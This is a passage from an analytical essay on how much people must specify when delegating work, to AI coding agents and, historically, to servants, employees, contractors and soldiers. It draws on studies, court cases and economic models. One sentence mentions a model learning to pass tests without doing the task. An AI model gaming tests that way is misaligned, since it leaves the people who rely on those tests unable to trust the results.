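A developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have the repaired code. In the best combination, a single condition from GPT-4 was correct only 39 per cent of the time. Some conditions would not run, and nearly half of those that did were wrong, so the developer would have had to work out which alarms to believe. Even a correct condition may be too weak to catch many bugs. In a separate set of Python exercises, nearly half the conditions included a check on the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number. On average,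 these conditions rejected only 27 per cent of faulty programs.

Lahiri co-authored both the TiCoder and Defects4J studies. The studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models would probably write both better conditions and better code, so we can't tell from these studies how much the conditions would add now.

### Does a full specification turn into code?

If writing a specification takes as much work as writing the program, there is little point in delegating the program. Gonzalez makes this objection in Haskell for all, arguing that people who expect to manage a team of agents through specifications assume that specifying the work takes less work than doing it. OpenAI's Symphony document, for example, includes a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task, and a programmer would write almost the same formula in the code. The delay is 10 seconds after the first failure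 and doubles each time, up to a maximum that is normally five minutes.

She also doubts that more detail guarantees the right result. YAML, a format for configuration files, has an extremely detailed specification and a set of tests, yet she says most programs that read YAML don't follow the specification completely.

The "remove duplicates" example supports her side. The whole function, which keeps each number occurring exactly once, fits on one line and is shorter than Lahiri's two-part condition.

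Sorting a list of names is a better example for Lahiri. To specify the result completely, a principal only has to require that the names be in alphabetical order and that each appear as often as it did before. The principal doesn't have to write the program, which also needs a method for sorting the names, and fast methods can be complicated.

So Gonzalez's objection depends on the task. It is strong when the principal cares about the details themselves, as with Symphony's waiting times, because somebody has to choose them and writing them in English saves little. Lahiri accepts that at the far end of his range, the specification is the program. His case for tests and simple conditions still holds, because they can catch a misunderstanding without describing everything.

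### Whether longer specifications help

Another objection is that long specifications can confuse models. O'Reilly warns that old plans and half-valid examples pile up beside the current requirements until a model can't tell which to follow. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) gave models up to 19 requirements at once and found that they neglected some as the number grew. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that other researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern. In one experiment with up to 500 simple rules, the strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

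Newer models still have trouble when requirements affect one another. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested in *When Requirements Interact* (2026), succeeded in 74 per cent of its attempts at such coding tasks.

But length alone may not be the cause. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), agents failed every time with a long description of a task and always succeeded with a short one. The long version lacked the exact names that the task required, and once the researchers added them, it worked as well as the short one.

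The content of the extra text also matters. Many teams keep a file of standing instructions that tell coding agents how the project works and how the team likes things done. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that files written by developers raised success by 2.4 per cent on average, which could be chance, and raised costs by up to 19 per cent. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents. The agents mostly failed at the programming itself, which more knowledge of the project wouldn't have fixed.

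By contrast, *Specification Before Generation* (2026) tested a short, fixed statement of what must be true of the finished code, in tasks involving things like money and access rights. The statement reduced nine kinds of defect in code from five current models and never made the results worse. Code can avoid all nine defects and still be wrong, a limitation noted in the paper.

Even for short requests, however, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identified 47 programming problems on which less precise wording consistently produced better code. Together, these results support writing a few clear requirements for the outcome more than writing a long document about everything. They are less of a problem for Lahiri than for someone who relies on prose, because a computer can check a formal condition after the model has finished, whether or not the model read it.

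### Only the user knows what the user meant

Lahiri concedes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Councilman and colleagues describe the difficulty using two sets. U contains every program the user would accept, and S contains every program that satisfies the specification. The specification is sound if S contains all of U, and complete if S contains nothing outside U. A verifier can prove that a program belongs to S but not that it belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's head.

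They propose a formal language close enough to English for the user to read and confirm. Their system, Astrogator, does this for Ansible, a language for managing servers. On 21 tasks, it verified 83 per cent of the correct programs and identified 92 per cent of the incorrect ones. They expect even a good description to leave gaps. For example, a user who asks for a file to be created at a certain location hasn't said who should own it.

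One objection to this view is that people who have no time to read AI-written code may also have no time to read AI-written specifications, which models can produce just as quickly. A user who approves a specification without reading it still doesn't know whether the program does what she wants, even if a computer has verified that the program meets the specification.

Lahiri proposes asking for less of the user's attention and using it better. Once a user has approved a test, the computer can run it after every later change. A single well-chosen condition on a data structure can also replace hundreds of conditions on the functions that use it. But he lists as unsolved the problem of choosing what to ask users when a program is too large for TiCoder's method. Tests also lose some of their value if a model learns to pass them without doing the task.

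### Work with no checkable output

Most of this evidence comes from short, self-contained programming exercises, and Lahiri admits that it is unclear what a condition on the output would mean for some real software. The case is harder to make outside software. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that ordinary language should not fully replace formal languages, discusses systems that generate music from a description and can also take a musical example as a guide. The example gives the system more information about what the user wants, but it doesn't give a computer a way to decide whether the new piece is good.

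A computer can check parts of some written work. A solicitor could have a program confirm that a letter names the right client, quotes the contract accurately and gives the correct deadline. She would still have to read it to judge whether it might offend the other side. If she trains or selects an AI system only on the parts a program can check, those parts risk improving at the expense of the rest, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

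For exploratory work, such as comparing designs or summarising research, O'Reilly recommends specifying boundaries rather than results. The person delegating the work states what must not happen, what evidence she needs, and which decisions a human has to make. This advice is useful but close to what a manager would tell a human researcher, and very little of it needs formal notation.

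## How much employees and contractors were ever told

Whether the need to specify intentions is new depends partly on how much people told employees and contractors before they delegated work to machines. Contracts, court cases and interviews with businesspeople suggest that people delegating work usually named the task or the goods, sometimes in great detail, but often said very little about what should happen if something went wrong.

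### A housekeeper's order

Francis Lieber's *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, a treatise on interpretation whose second edition appeared in 1839, contains a famous example of how little an order can say. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber lists eight things she has left the servant to understand:

1. He should go now, or when he has finished what he is doing. If it is already evening, he should go the next day at the usual hour.
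2. The money is for the meat and isn't a present.
3. He should buy the sort of meat this household normally uses for soup.
4. He should get the best he can for a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's usual butcher, or at least somewhere convenient.
6. He should bring back the change.
7. He shouldn't add anything unpleasant or harmful to the meat.
8. The meat is for the family and not for him.

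The servant works all this out so easily that he hardly notices doing it. In *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, Eskridge (1995) explains that the order seems straightforward because both people share assumptions that nothing on the errand proves wrong. If the usual butcher has closed, or the servant hears that tonight's guest doesn't eat beef, he has a real decision to make.

The servant learned the eight things in different ways. Somebody must once have shown him which butcher the family uses and what goes into its soup, so the order can be short partly because of those earlier instructions. On his first day he would have needed a longer order. But probably nobody ever told him not to poison the meat. An order therefore contains only part of what the principal has told the recipient over the years, and the recipient also knows a good deal that no principal ever told him.

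### Does the list ever end?

Lieber argues that the housekeeper could not have prevented every misunderstanding by stating all eight conditions, because each would have needed further conditions to explain it. "Where would be the end?" he asks. If she tells the servant to pay a fair price, she hasn't said what counts as fair when every butcher in town has just raised his prices. He concludes that people always have to leave part of their meaning to common sense and good faith.

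This argument against complete specification doesn't hold for every task. Once Lahiri's condition for removing duplicates is extended slightly, to fix the order and stop the program adding copies, it determines the right answer for every possible list of numbers. No further explanation is needed because the task involves only lists and counting has a fixed meaning. In the errand, nobody could list everything harmful that a servant might add to the meat, and the servant would still have to interpret the word "harmful".

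Even for the errand, though, an endless list of conditions may not matter much. Suppose misunderstandings over the bare order cost the housekeeper 16 pence a month in spoiled soup, and each round of explanation costs 3 pence of her time and halves the remaining loss. The first round saves 8 pence and the second saves 4, so both are worthwhile. Further rounds would never eliminate the loss, and the third would save only 2 pence, so she stops after two and accepts a loss of 4 pence a month.

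The regress makes it impossible to specify an open-ended task completely in ordinary language. How much to say depends on what the explanation costs, what it saves, and who receives it. If a servant from another country would cause 64 pence of trouble a month, four rounds of explanation would be worthwhile instead of two. On this reasoning, principals have always had to say more to strangers.

Lieber also believed that too much detail does harm, because a hostile reader can exploit it. A servant looking for an excuse could say that a housekeeper who had listed seven conditions would have mentioned the eighth if she cared about it. Lieber's evidence is the English statutes of his day, which were so repetitive that Sir Robert Peel told Parliament how much he disliked reading them. Peel's complaint shows that the statutes were tedious, but shorter ones might have caused just as many disputes.

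### Choosing the task later

A housekeeper hires a servant before she knows what she will want him to do on most days. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) models why this can suit both sides. Under what Simon calls a sales contract, the worker promises a particular task at an agreed price. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within limits. According to *Complexity and Contract*, the advantage is that authority lets the employer put off the decision until the uncertainty has gone.

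Take a shopkeeper who wants help on Saturday. The assistant could serve customers (task A), which costs her 1 in effort, or unload stock (task B), which costs her 2. If the shop is busy, serving is worth 10 to the shopkeeper and unloading is worth 2. If a delivery comes instead, the values are the other way round. Both kinds of Saturday are equally likely. The table gives the value of the work minus its cost to the assistant:

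| Agreement | Busy shop | Delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve (A) | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 5 |
| Always unload (B) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 |
| Shopkeeper chooses on the day | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

Choosing on the day is worth 3.5 more than the better of the two fixed agreements. The assistant will want a slightly higher wage because her average cost rises from 1 to 1.5, but the gain easily covers it.

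They could also have written down on Friday that she will serve if the shop is busy and unload if a delivery comes. This small version of the complete contingent contract would yield 8.5 too, and it is practical here because there are only two tasks and two kinds of day. An employment contract gets the same result without anyone listing the possibilities.

This supports part of each side's case. The shopkeeper specifies almost nothing when he hires the assistant, and he never has to give her instructions for the kinds of Saturday that don't occur. He still has to tell her what to do on the day, but that instruction is much shorter than a full contract would have been.

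The example also assumes that "unload the stock" tells the assistant everything she needs to know. Simon's reasoning explains why an employer leaves the task open. Lieber's example starts later, after the employer has chosen the task and given the order, and his reasoning explains why the order still leaves things out.

### When the employer's freedom costs too much

A fixed agreement is sometimes better than letting the employer choose. Suppose that every Saturday serving is worth 6 to the shopkeeper and unloading is worth 6.1, while the assistant's costs stay at 1 and 2. Because the wage is already agreed, the shopkeeper considers only what each task is worth to him and chooses unloading. Their combined gain is then 6.1 − 2 = 4.1, compared with 6 − 1 = 5 under a fixed agreement to serve, because unloading is worth only 0.1 more to him and costs the assistant 1 more.

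If the assistant expects this, she will ask for a higher wage, so the shopkeeper loses too. Simon's model therefore also covers the limits both sides would sensibly put on the employer's authority. Here they could agree that she will never unload stock. In the earlier example, the same limit would have left them 3.5 worse off.

They could also bargain on the day. If the assistant offered to give up 0.5 of her wage to stay at the till, both would be better off. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, finds that such bargains can fail when neither side knows how much the task matters to the other. An employer may then order work that burdens the worker more than it benefits the employer. Even so, Raith concludes that it is usually better to keep any task that is ever worth doing within the employer's authority, because people can negotiate their way out of a bad order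 more easily than they can negotiate to add a task the agreement excludes. On his account, the limits on that authority may serve mainly to tell workers what they are taking on and to settle the wage.

Raith also disputes the idea that only employees get their instructions later. He points out that an independent IT specialist will work on a client's database rather than its website if that is what the client currently needs. Unlike an employee, the specialist can turn the job down or charge extra for it. If Raith is right, people give many of their instructions at the last minute to both employees and contractors.

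### What employees sign

According to James (2001), in *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents*, most employees sign no formal contract of employment. Those who do usually sign a simple document giving the starting wage, starting date and hours. Employers typically save detailed contracts for senior people and those with exceptional skills.

The length of an employment contract is poor evidence of how much the employer specified about the work. James finds that employees with formal contracts typically have much more freedom to decide what to do than those without. The contracts usually cover pay, the grounds for dismissal, confidential information and working for competitors. A finance director may sign a thirty-page contract that doesn't explain how to run the finances.

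James supposes that production would probably stop if employers held workers to the exact terms of their contracts. Trade unions have sometimes applied a similar idea by working to rule, doing exactly what the written rules require and nothing more.

In April 1972, during a pay dispute with British Rail, three railway unions told their members to work strictly to the rule book and to refuse overtime and Sunday work. Train services suffered badly. The government wanted a court to order a ballot of the workers, but because the action was short of a strike, the court could do so only if the workers were breaking their contracts. The unions argued that their members could not be breaking their contracts by following the rules to the letter.

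In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that railway employees could not breach their contracts by following their rule book to the letter. Lord Denning gave the example of a driver whose employer asks to be taken to the station but doesn't tell him to hurry, because there is plenty of time. If the driver deliberately goes slowly so that his employer misses the train, he has broken his contract, even though he did drive to the station. Lord Justice Roskill held that railway employees had an implied duty not to obey instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupted the system they were there to run. Lord Justice Buckley relied on an implied duty to serve the employer faithfully.

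All three judges described an obligation that was not in the rule book. For example, if a rule requires a driver to check his engine but sets no time limit, a driver who wants his train to leave on time will spend only as long as a sensible check takes.

The dispute shows that British Rail depended on its staff to read the rules with the railway's purpose in mind, but it doesn't show how much the rules left out. The ban on overtime and Sunday work would have reduced services by itself. The railway workers were also trying to cause delays, so they had a reason to choose the slowest reading of any ambiguous rule. A well-meaning newcomer with only the rule book would probably have caused less disruption.

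### What manufacturers agreed on

Contractors share less history with the people who hire them than employees do, so we might expect their agreements to be more detailed. The law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms to find out how businesses dealt with each other in practice. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and many made machinery.

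*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) distinguishes four issues in a deal: what each side will do, what happens if circumstances change, what happens if the work is defective, and whether a court could enforce the agreement. Its example is an order for ten taxicabs. The buyer and seller may describe the cars with great care, and both may assume, without saying so, that the buyer can cancel if his business collapses. If a cab breaks down, the seller may assume that he only has to repair it, while the buyer expects compensation for lost fares. They may never have considered whether their agreement is legally binding.

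Many of these businesses had detailed written terms. One manufacturer's purchase order had 24 paragraphs of small print on the back, on subjects ranging from welding to acts of God. But the seller usually replied with his own form, which had ten to fifty paragraphs in his favour. A clerk with 100 to 500 such forms to check in a day would compare the goods and the price on the front and file both forms. Lawyers call this exchange the battle of the forms. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed said the two sets of small print often conflicted, and nine of 16 sales managers said the parties frequently never agreed on which set applied.

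One packaging manufacturer had checked its own orders, taking five days in each of four years. It looked for orders in which the two sides had not agreed on terms or had not formed a contract at all:

| Year | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| 1953 | 75.0% |
| 1954 | 69.4% |
| 1955 | 71.5% |
| 1956 | 59.5% |

The company was taking a real risk, because it printed each customer's design on the packaging and couldn't sell it to anyone else.

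These customers did specify what they wanted. Macaulay reports that even when the small print conflicted, the buyer and seller almost always agreed on the goods and the price. The lawyers who complained that businessmen were too casual admitted that a brief letter or telephone call would still describe what each side was to do. The gaps were mostly about accidents, delays and defects.

Some gaps did concern the work itself. Engineers at a car parts company had several times ordered expensive machines, carefully specifying the type of machine and how the supplier should build it, but forgetting to require that it produce any particular result. A lawyer and an auditor both told Macaulay that most contract disputes came from ambiguous specifications.

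When something went wrong, people often ignored even the terms they had. Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 widgets at $1 each, then cancels after the seller, who expected a $200 profit, has spent $300. The law as Macaulay describes it would give the seller $500, but in practice he would probably ask for little more than his $300. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel on roughly these terms, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept it. One of them, whose company made paper, said, "You can't ask a man to eat paper." Custom had replaced a legal rule that already covered the case.

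Macaulay thinks businesses could manage with so little planning because the people who wrote and read specifications were experienced professionals who knew the customs of their trades and wanted to do business with each other again. Most manufactured goods can also be tested, so there is seldom much room for honest disagreement about whether the seller delivered the right thing. A homeowner who wants a beautiful bathroom has no such test, and may never hire the same builder again.

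Businesses wrote more down when the stakes were higher. Two manufacturers of special machines negotiated every contract carefully because each machine tied up so much of their money. The sale of the Empire State Building involved more than 100 lawyers and produced a 400-page contract. Detailed contracts also helped inside large companies, because a sales manager who understood what the customer wanted still had to tell the production manager.

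Macaulay called his study preliminary and warned that his choice of companies might well have biased it. The packaging figures come from one firm. But the interviews count equally against the claims that contractors in general worked from full written instructions and that they worked from none.

### Fixed price or cost-plus

A client who knows her plans are incomplete can choose a cost-plus contract, which makes changes easier. She pays the builder's actual costs and a fee, so she can move a door without much argument, but he has little reason to economise. Under a fixed-price contract, he does the job for an agreed sum and keeps whatever he saves, which gives him a good reason to work efficiently. But if she then wants to move the door, they have to negotiate a new price, and by that time she can't easily hire anyone else.

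Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model this choice for a buyer who also has to pay for a thorough design. They find that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects. Some invented figures show why. Suppose that a fixed price makes the builder careful enough to save £2,000, but that each change costs £500 in delay and haggling. Under cost-plus, each change costs only £100. The fixed price is cheaper overall if

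400 × number of changes < 2,000,

that is, if there are fewer than five changes. A garden wall will probably need fewer than that, while an old house with unknown pipes may need more.

The client could instead pay an architect to foresee more of the changes, which makes sense if the drawings cost less than the haggling they prevent. Otherwise, she is better off deciding later, as the shopkeeper does on Saturday morning. Both the client and the shopkeeper know that their specifications are incomplete and arrange an easy way to add to them.

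### What changes cost on California's highways

Highway contracts are a good place to look for the cost of incomplete specifications, because the buyer writes down so much in advance. When California's Department of Transportation, known as Caltrans, wants to repave a road, its engineers list every item of work and estimate the quantities. They also publish detailed plans. Contractors bid a price for each unit, and the lowest total normally wins. A simplified bid might look like this:

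| Item | Estimated quantity | Price per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 25,000 tons | $25 | $625,000 |
| Sidewalk | 10,000 square yards | $9 | $90,000 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | $5 | $250 |
| Whole bid | | | $715,250 |

*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) used such bids to estimate the cost of changes to the plans. A 2007 draft of the paper describes 414 paving contracts from 1999 and 2000, on which 271 contractors made 1,938 bids. The average contract had 33 items, and one had 255. Still, the quantities the contractors used almost never matched the estimates, and workers sometimes found problems nobody had planned for, such as unstable ground under the road. The final price exceeded the winning bid by $155,092 on average, or about 5.2 per cent of the engineers' estimate.

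The overrun doesn't show how much the gaps cost, because if the ground needs extra gravel, Caltrans has to pay for it whether or not the engineers foresaw the problem. The researchers wanted to measure what they call adaptation costs, which include the disruption when crews stop and reorganise and the time spent arguing about payment. Nobody records these separately, so they inferred them from the bids.

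The researchers reasoned that contractors have seen many such projects and can guess how the plans will change. If a contractor expects $1 of extra profit from a change, competition should make him lower his bid by $1. But for certain kinds of change, they found that bids were about $2 higher for each $1 of expected extra payment. Each extra dollar must therefore have come with roughly $3 of additional costs, $1 to offset the payment and $2 to account for the higher bid.

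In the published version, Bajari and colleagues put adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid. On a $1 million contract, Caltrans would pay $75,000 to $140,000, through the contractors' bids, for the trouble of changing the plans. The mark-ups that contractors could charge because of private information or weak competition were much smaller.

These estimates assume that contractors foresaw the changes well. The projects that changed most may also have been harder in ways that the engineers' cost estimates missed, which would make changes look more expensive than they were. To address this, the researchers accounted for each firm's costs and its distance from the site, and in the draft they also used differences between the Caltrans engineers who approved the extra payments. The estimated adaptation costs were still large after these adjustments.

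The results lend some support to the argument that human recipients hid the cost of bad instructions. These contractors repaired the gaps in their instructions, and Caltrans paid for it without seeing a separate charge for unclear plans. That doesn't show Caltrans should have specified more, because surveying the ground under every road would also cost money.

A contractor can also profit from a mistake in the specification by keeping quiet about it. Suppose a bidder on the job in the table realises that it will take 30,000 tons of asphalt and only 7,000 square yards of sidewalk. If he raises his asphalt price to $26.60 and cuts his sidewalk price to $5, his total bid is still $715,250, but he will receive $20,000 more. Bajari and colleagues found only a little of this pricing, perhaps because Caltrans can reject bids with odd prices. An item that ran 10 per cent over its estimate had a unit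 price about a quarter of one per cent higher.

Some failures are much larger. On Boston's "Big Dig" highway project, 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts added $1.6 billion to the cost. The *Boston Globe*, whose figures the 2007 draft cites, traced $737 million of this to incomplete designs.

### What the law fills in

When people disagree about something their agreement never mentioned, a court may find an implied term, such as the worker's duty not to break the vase. English judges use a test from *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), in which they imagine an officious bystander suggesting the missing term during the negotiations. If both sides would have impatiently told him that of course it was included, the court will imply it. Most of Lieber's eight conditions would pass this test. For example, if a bystander had asked whether the servant should bring back the change, both the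 housekeeper and the servant would have immediately said yes.

The test helps much less with gaps over which reasonable people would differ. If a bystander had asked Macaulay's buyer and seller who should pay for the lost taxi fares, they would have disagreed. A court can't use the test to decide for them, because there was no answer they both took for granted.

Other terms apply to a whole class of agreements, whatever the parties had in mind. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a builder who works for a homeowner to use reasonable care and skill, and a contract can't remove that duty. If they haven't agreed on a date or a price, the Act's default rules require the builder to finish within a reasonable time and the homeowner to pay a reasonable price.

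Employment depends heavily on default rules. In the United States, either side can normally end the job at any time and for almost any reason, except prohibited ones such as race or religion. James notes that most formal contracts replace this default with a promise to dismiss the employee only for good cause. He quotes the economist Scott Masten, who argued that employers and workers could in theory write all such rules into each contract, but would have to repeat the entire case law to do so. An employee who agrees only to a wage and a starting date therefore accepts a long set of terms that she has probably never read.

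These terms cover rights at length but include very little about what the employer wants done on a given day. They give him the authority to tell the employee what to do and require her to obey reasonably, but they don't cover how she should interpret his instructions.

Section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, allows an agent to do what the principal has asked for or implied, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. In law, an agent is someone who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, which includes employees but not every contractor. The agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes and objectives at the time. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs.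 Otherwise, the agent should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the duty to be loyal to the principal.

A manager might ask a clerk to "remove the duplicates" from a list of serial numbers. If the clerk knows that the manager wants every repeated number removed entirely, he can't keep one copy of each and defend this as what most people mean by the phrase. If he has no way of knowing, and nothing suggests that he should ask, he can rely on the usual meaning.

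The section also affects who pays for a misunderstanding. Suppose a gallery owner sends an assistant to an auction to buy "the small landscape", but the auction has two. If the assistant reasonably chooses the wrong one, he has acted within his authority, and the owner must pay for the painting. If he could easily have telephoned her, it is harder to call his choice reasonable. The section defines an agent's authority, and section 8.09 adds the duty to stay within it and to follow lawful instructions.

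Many of these rules only require the recipient to be reasonable. They leave the decision to the recipient, and to a judge if the principal later complains, instead of settling the case in advance. That makes it harder to argue that delegation always required specification by counting all these rules as part of the specification, written by judges and legislators instead of the principal.

### Employees, contractors and programs

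A conventional program cannot apply a rule telling it to be reasonable. Who bears the loss from a wrong guess also depends on who or what receives the instructions. An employer generally bears the loss from an employee's honest mistakes and has to compensate outsiders harmed by them. Whether a contractor bears the loss depends largely on the form of contract and on whether he took proper care. If a programmer guesses wrongly about what users want, the users often bear the loss, because software licences commonly disclaim liability for it.

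| | Employee | Contractor | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the principal states beforehand | Usually the wage, the hours and the general kind of work. Particular tasks come later. | The goods or the job and usually the price, sometimes in great detail. Often little about accidents, delays and defects. | Every operation, in code, though the principal may have described the task to a programmer in ordinary language. |
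| Who fills the gaps | The employee, from experience and custom, or the employer if she asks. Default rules cover pay, dismissal and similar matters. | The contractor, from the customs of the trade. The two sides renegotiate larger changes, and a court may decide if they fall out. | The programmer, before the program runs. Nobody does while it is running. |
| Who bears the cost of a wrong guess | Mainly the employer, though the employee may lose her job. | The contractor, if he was careless or set a fixed price too low. The client, if her plans were wrong, partly through higher bids. | Usually the user or whoever relies on the result, unless a contract makes the supplier pay. |

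## How well people and AI systems recover what was meant

Lieber's housekeeper could keep her order short because she trusted the servant to work out the rest. Such trust makes sense only if the recipient of a short instruction usually completes it roughly as the principal would have. Researchers have tested this on both people and AI systems.

### Orders for a battle that changes

Armies have worked harder than most employers at getting intentions across. Mollick's list of delegation documents includes the Marines' five-paragraph order, and US Army doctrine has included the "commander's intent" since 1982. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome, written so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. The Army took the idea from the nineteenth-century German army, whose leaders gave up some control so that subordinates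 would use their own judgement.

An experiment published in 2000 tested how well this worked in four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own companies' orders and present them to him. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

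The investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer complete their mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's overall goal. In the other, they had completed the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. In both situations, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide them. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company commander to do, each company commander said what he would do, and the battalion commander judged whether the answers matched.

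With four battalions, four company commanders in each and two reports, there were 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 matches, or 53 per cent. In three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the same decision by coincidence. In three others, the company commander's answer was substantially different, but his superior accepted it because he was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, only 11 of the 32 matched, or 34 per cent.

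Excluding the coincidences makes sense, but the other three are harder to dismiss. If an intention includes what the principal would say about cases he hasn't considered, his approval should matter. Counting those three would give 14 matches out of 32, or 44 per cent.

Company commanders who matched their superior's intent referred to his written or spoken statement of it, while those who didn't match it generally ignored the statement. Some failures had other causes. One officer wanted to move his company when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have hit it from the side. Others kept to their assigned mission even though events nearby threatened the battalion's larger goal. Sometimes a company commander and his superior disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

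The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and the results don't suggest that those who had worked for them longer did better. But the experiment included only 16 commanders, so it could have missed a real effect.

The experiment shows that trained officers can fail to do what their commander expects even when he has written down his purpose and they have had a week to study it, but it doesn't give a failure rate for people in general. The 32 episodes weren't independent, and even if they had been, 11 matches would be compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent. The investigator also chose moments when the plan no longer fit the situation, so the results leave out the ordinary orders these officers would have carried out without trouble. Some of the mismatches also came from poor tactics more than from misunderstanding.

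During a training exercise in California, a brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent, most of which told each unit how to do its job. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the mission, he replied impatiently that if the battalion got this wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. His answer was shorter than the written statement and explained the purpose better, which suggests that asking a question can clarify intent.

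### Speakers who think they have been clear

In Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), people read ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey one particular meaning, then estimated whether their listener had understood it. One sentence was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speakers overestimated how often listeners understood, even though the experimenters had warned them that the sentences were ambiguous.

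Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives figures for the 40 pairs who took part. Listeners misunderstood 39 per cent of the sentences, and speakers who thought they had succeeded were wrong 46 per cent of the time. These figures fit together badly, since they would mean that listeners did worse when the speaker was confident. The 46 per cent may really be the share of misunderstandings that speakers failed to notice. If so, and if speakers took 12 per cent of their successes for failures, they expected to succeed

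0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 ≈ 0.72

of the time, and actually succeeded 61 per cent of the time.

Keysar and Henly also played recordings to people who knew the intended meaning and asked them to judge what the listener had understood. These people did not systematically overestimate the listener's understanding. So knowing what a sentence is supposed to mean isn't enough to cause overestimation, and having said it yourself seems to matter. A manager may therefore learn more about how clear her brief is by asking a colleague to read it than by rereading it herself, even if the colleague already knows what she wants.

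*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) reports a larger experiment with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, who sat back to back. One person in each pair said a phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four possible meanings, for example that the other person was half an hour late. The researchers later played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese and gave them the four meanings in English to choose from. Random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time.

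| | Listener knew Chinese | Listener knew no Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Listener chose the right meaning | 44% | 35% |
| Listener's estimate of this | 85% | 65% |
| Speaker's estimate of this | 70% | 50% |

In 61 per cent of cases, both Mandarin speakers in a pair believed they had succeeded, and about half of those times they were both wrong. Neither would then have had a reason to ask or repeat anything. Their confidence was only weakly related to whether the listener was right, so feeling unsure would have been a poor guide to when to ask.

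These phrases are deliberately ambiguous, and the listeners had only a tone of voice as a clue. In an ordinary office, the listener would probably have noticed that he was half an hour late, and he could have replied, which the experiment didn't allow. The researchers think their results apply directly to emails, notes and other one-way messages, and more tentatively to conversation.

A reply doesn't always help, because it can be ambiguous too. The researchers tell the story of a Mr Bassok, who phoned a travel agent to book a ticket. She asked for his first initial and last name, and he said "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed them for the reservation. He told her that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname. She took its last two letters for "OK" and made out the ticket to Y. Bass.

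They also describe a 2010 study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. The incoming interns named the three most important things they had heard about each patient, and the departing interns named the three most important things they thought the incoming interns had understood. Both groups thought the handovers had gone well, but for 60 per cent of patients, the incoming intern did not regard the departing intern's most important point as the most important.

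This is better evidence about real delegation, because the interns shared a profession and could talk to each other. But it measures whether they agreed on what mattered most. An incoming intern might have heard about a patient's allergy and ranked something else higher, so the 60 per cent doesn't show how often information was lost, let alone how often patients were harmed.

### Repairs nobody saw, and failures nobody saw

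According to one argument, people always had to specify what they wanted but never noticed, because human recipients silently repaired their instructions. These studies support the related claim that people who delegate work overrate their own instructions. The speakers in the studies did so before seeing any results, so their overconfidence didn't depend on earlier good results.

But the same studies weaken the claim that recipients usually filled the gaps well. Some instructions may have seemed adequate because nobody traced the bad results back to them. If a company commander keeps to his orders and the battle goes badly, people may blame the enemy rather than the orders.

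This supports the view that the need to specify is old, since it suggests that short instructions caused people more problems than they realised. It also counts against the claim that competent colleagues never needed more than short instructions. How much this matters depends on how often ordinary instructions fail, which none of these studies measured.

### What language models guess

Researchers can test AI systems by removing part of an instruction and checking whether the system restores it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports a similar test, which used 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt included ten of the requirements, and the researchers checked whether the answers from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 also met the other ten.

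In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The models were much better at guessing what people usually want than what a certain kind of user would need on a particular occasion. They reached that level in 70.7 per cent of cases for format requirements common to many kinds of writing, such as starting with a summary, but in only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

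A model could also stop guessing correctly after an update. After a 2024 update, GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across several updates, large declines in meeting a requirement were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't state it as when it did. A company faces the same problem when it replaces an experienced clerk, but a developer, unlike the company, may not know that anything has changed.

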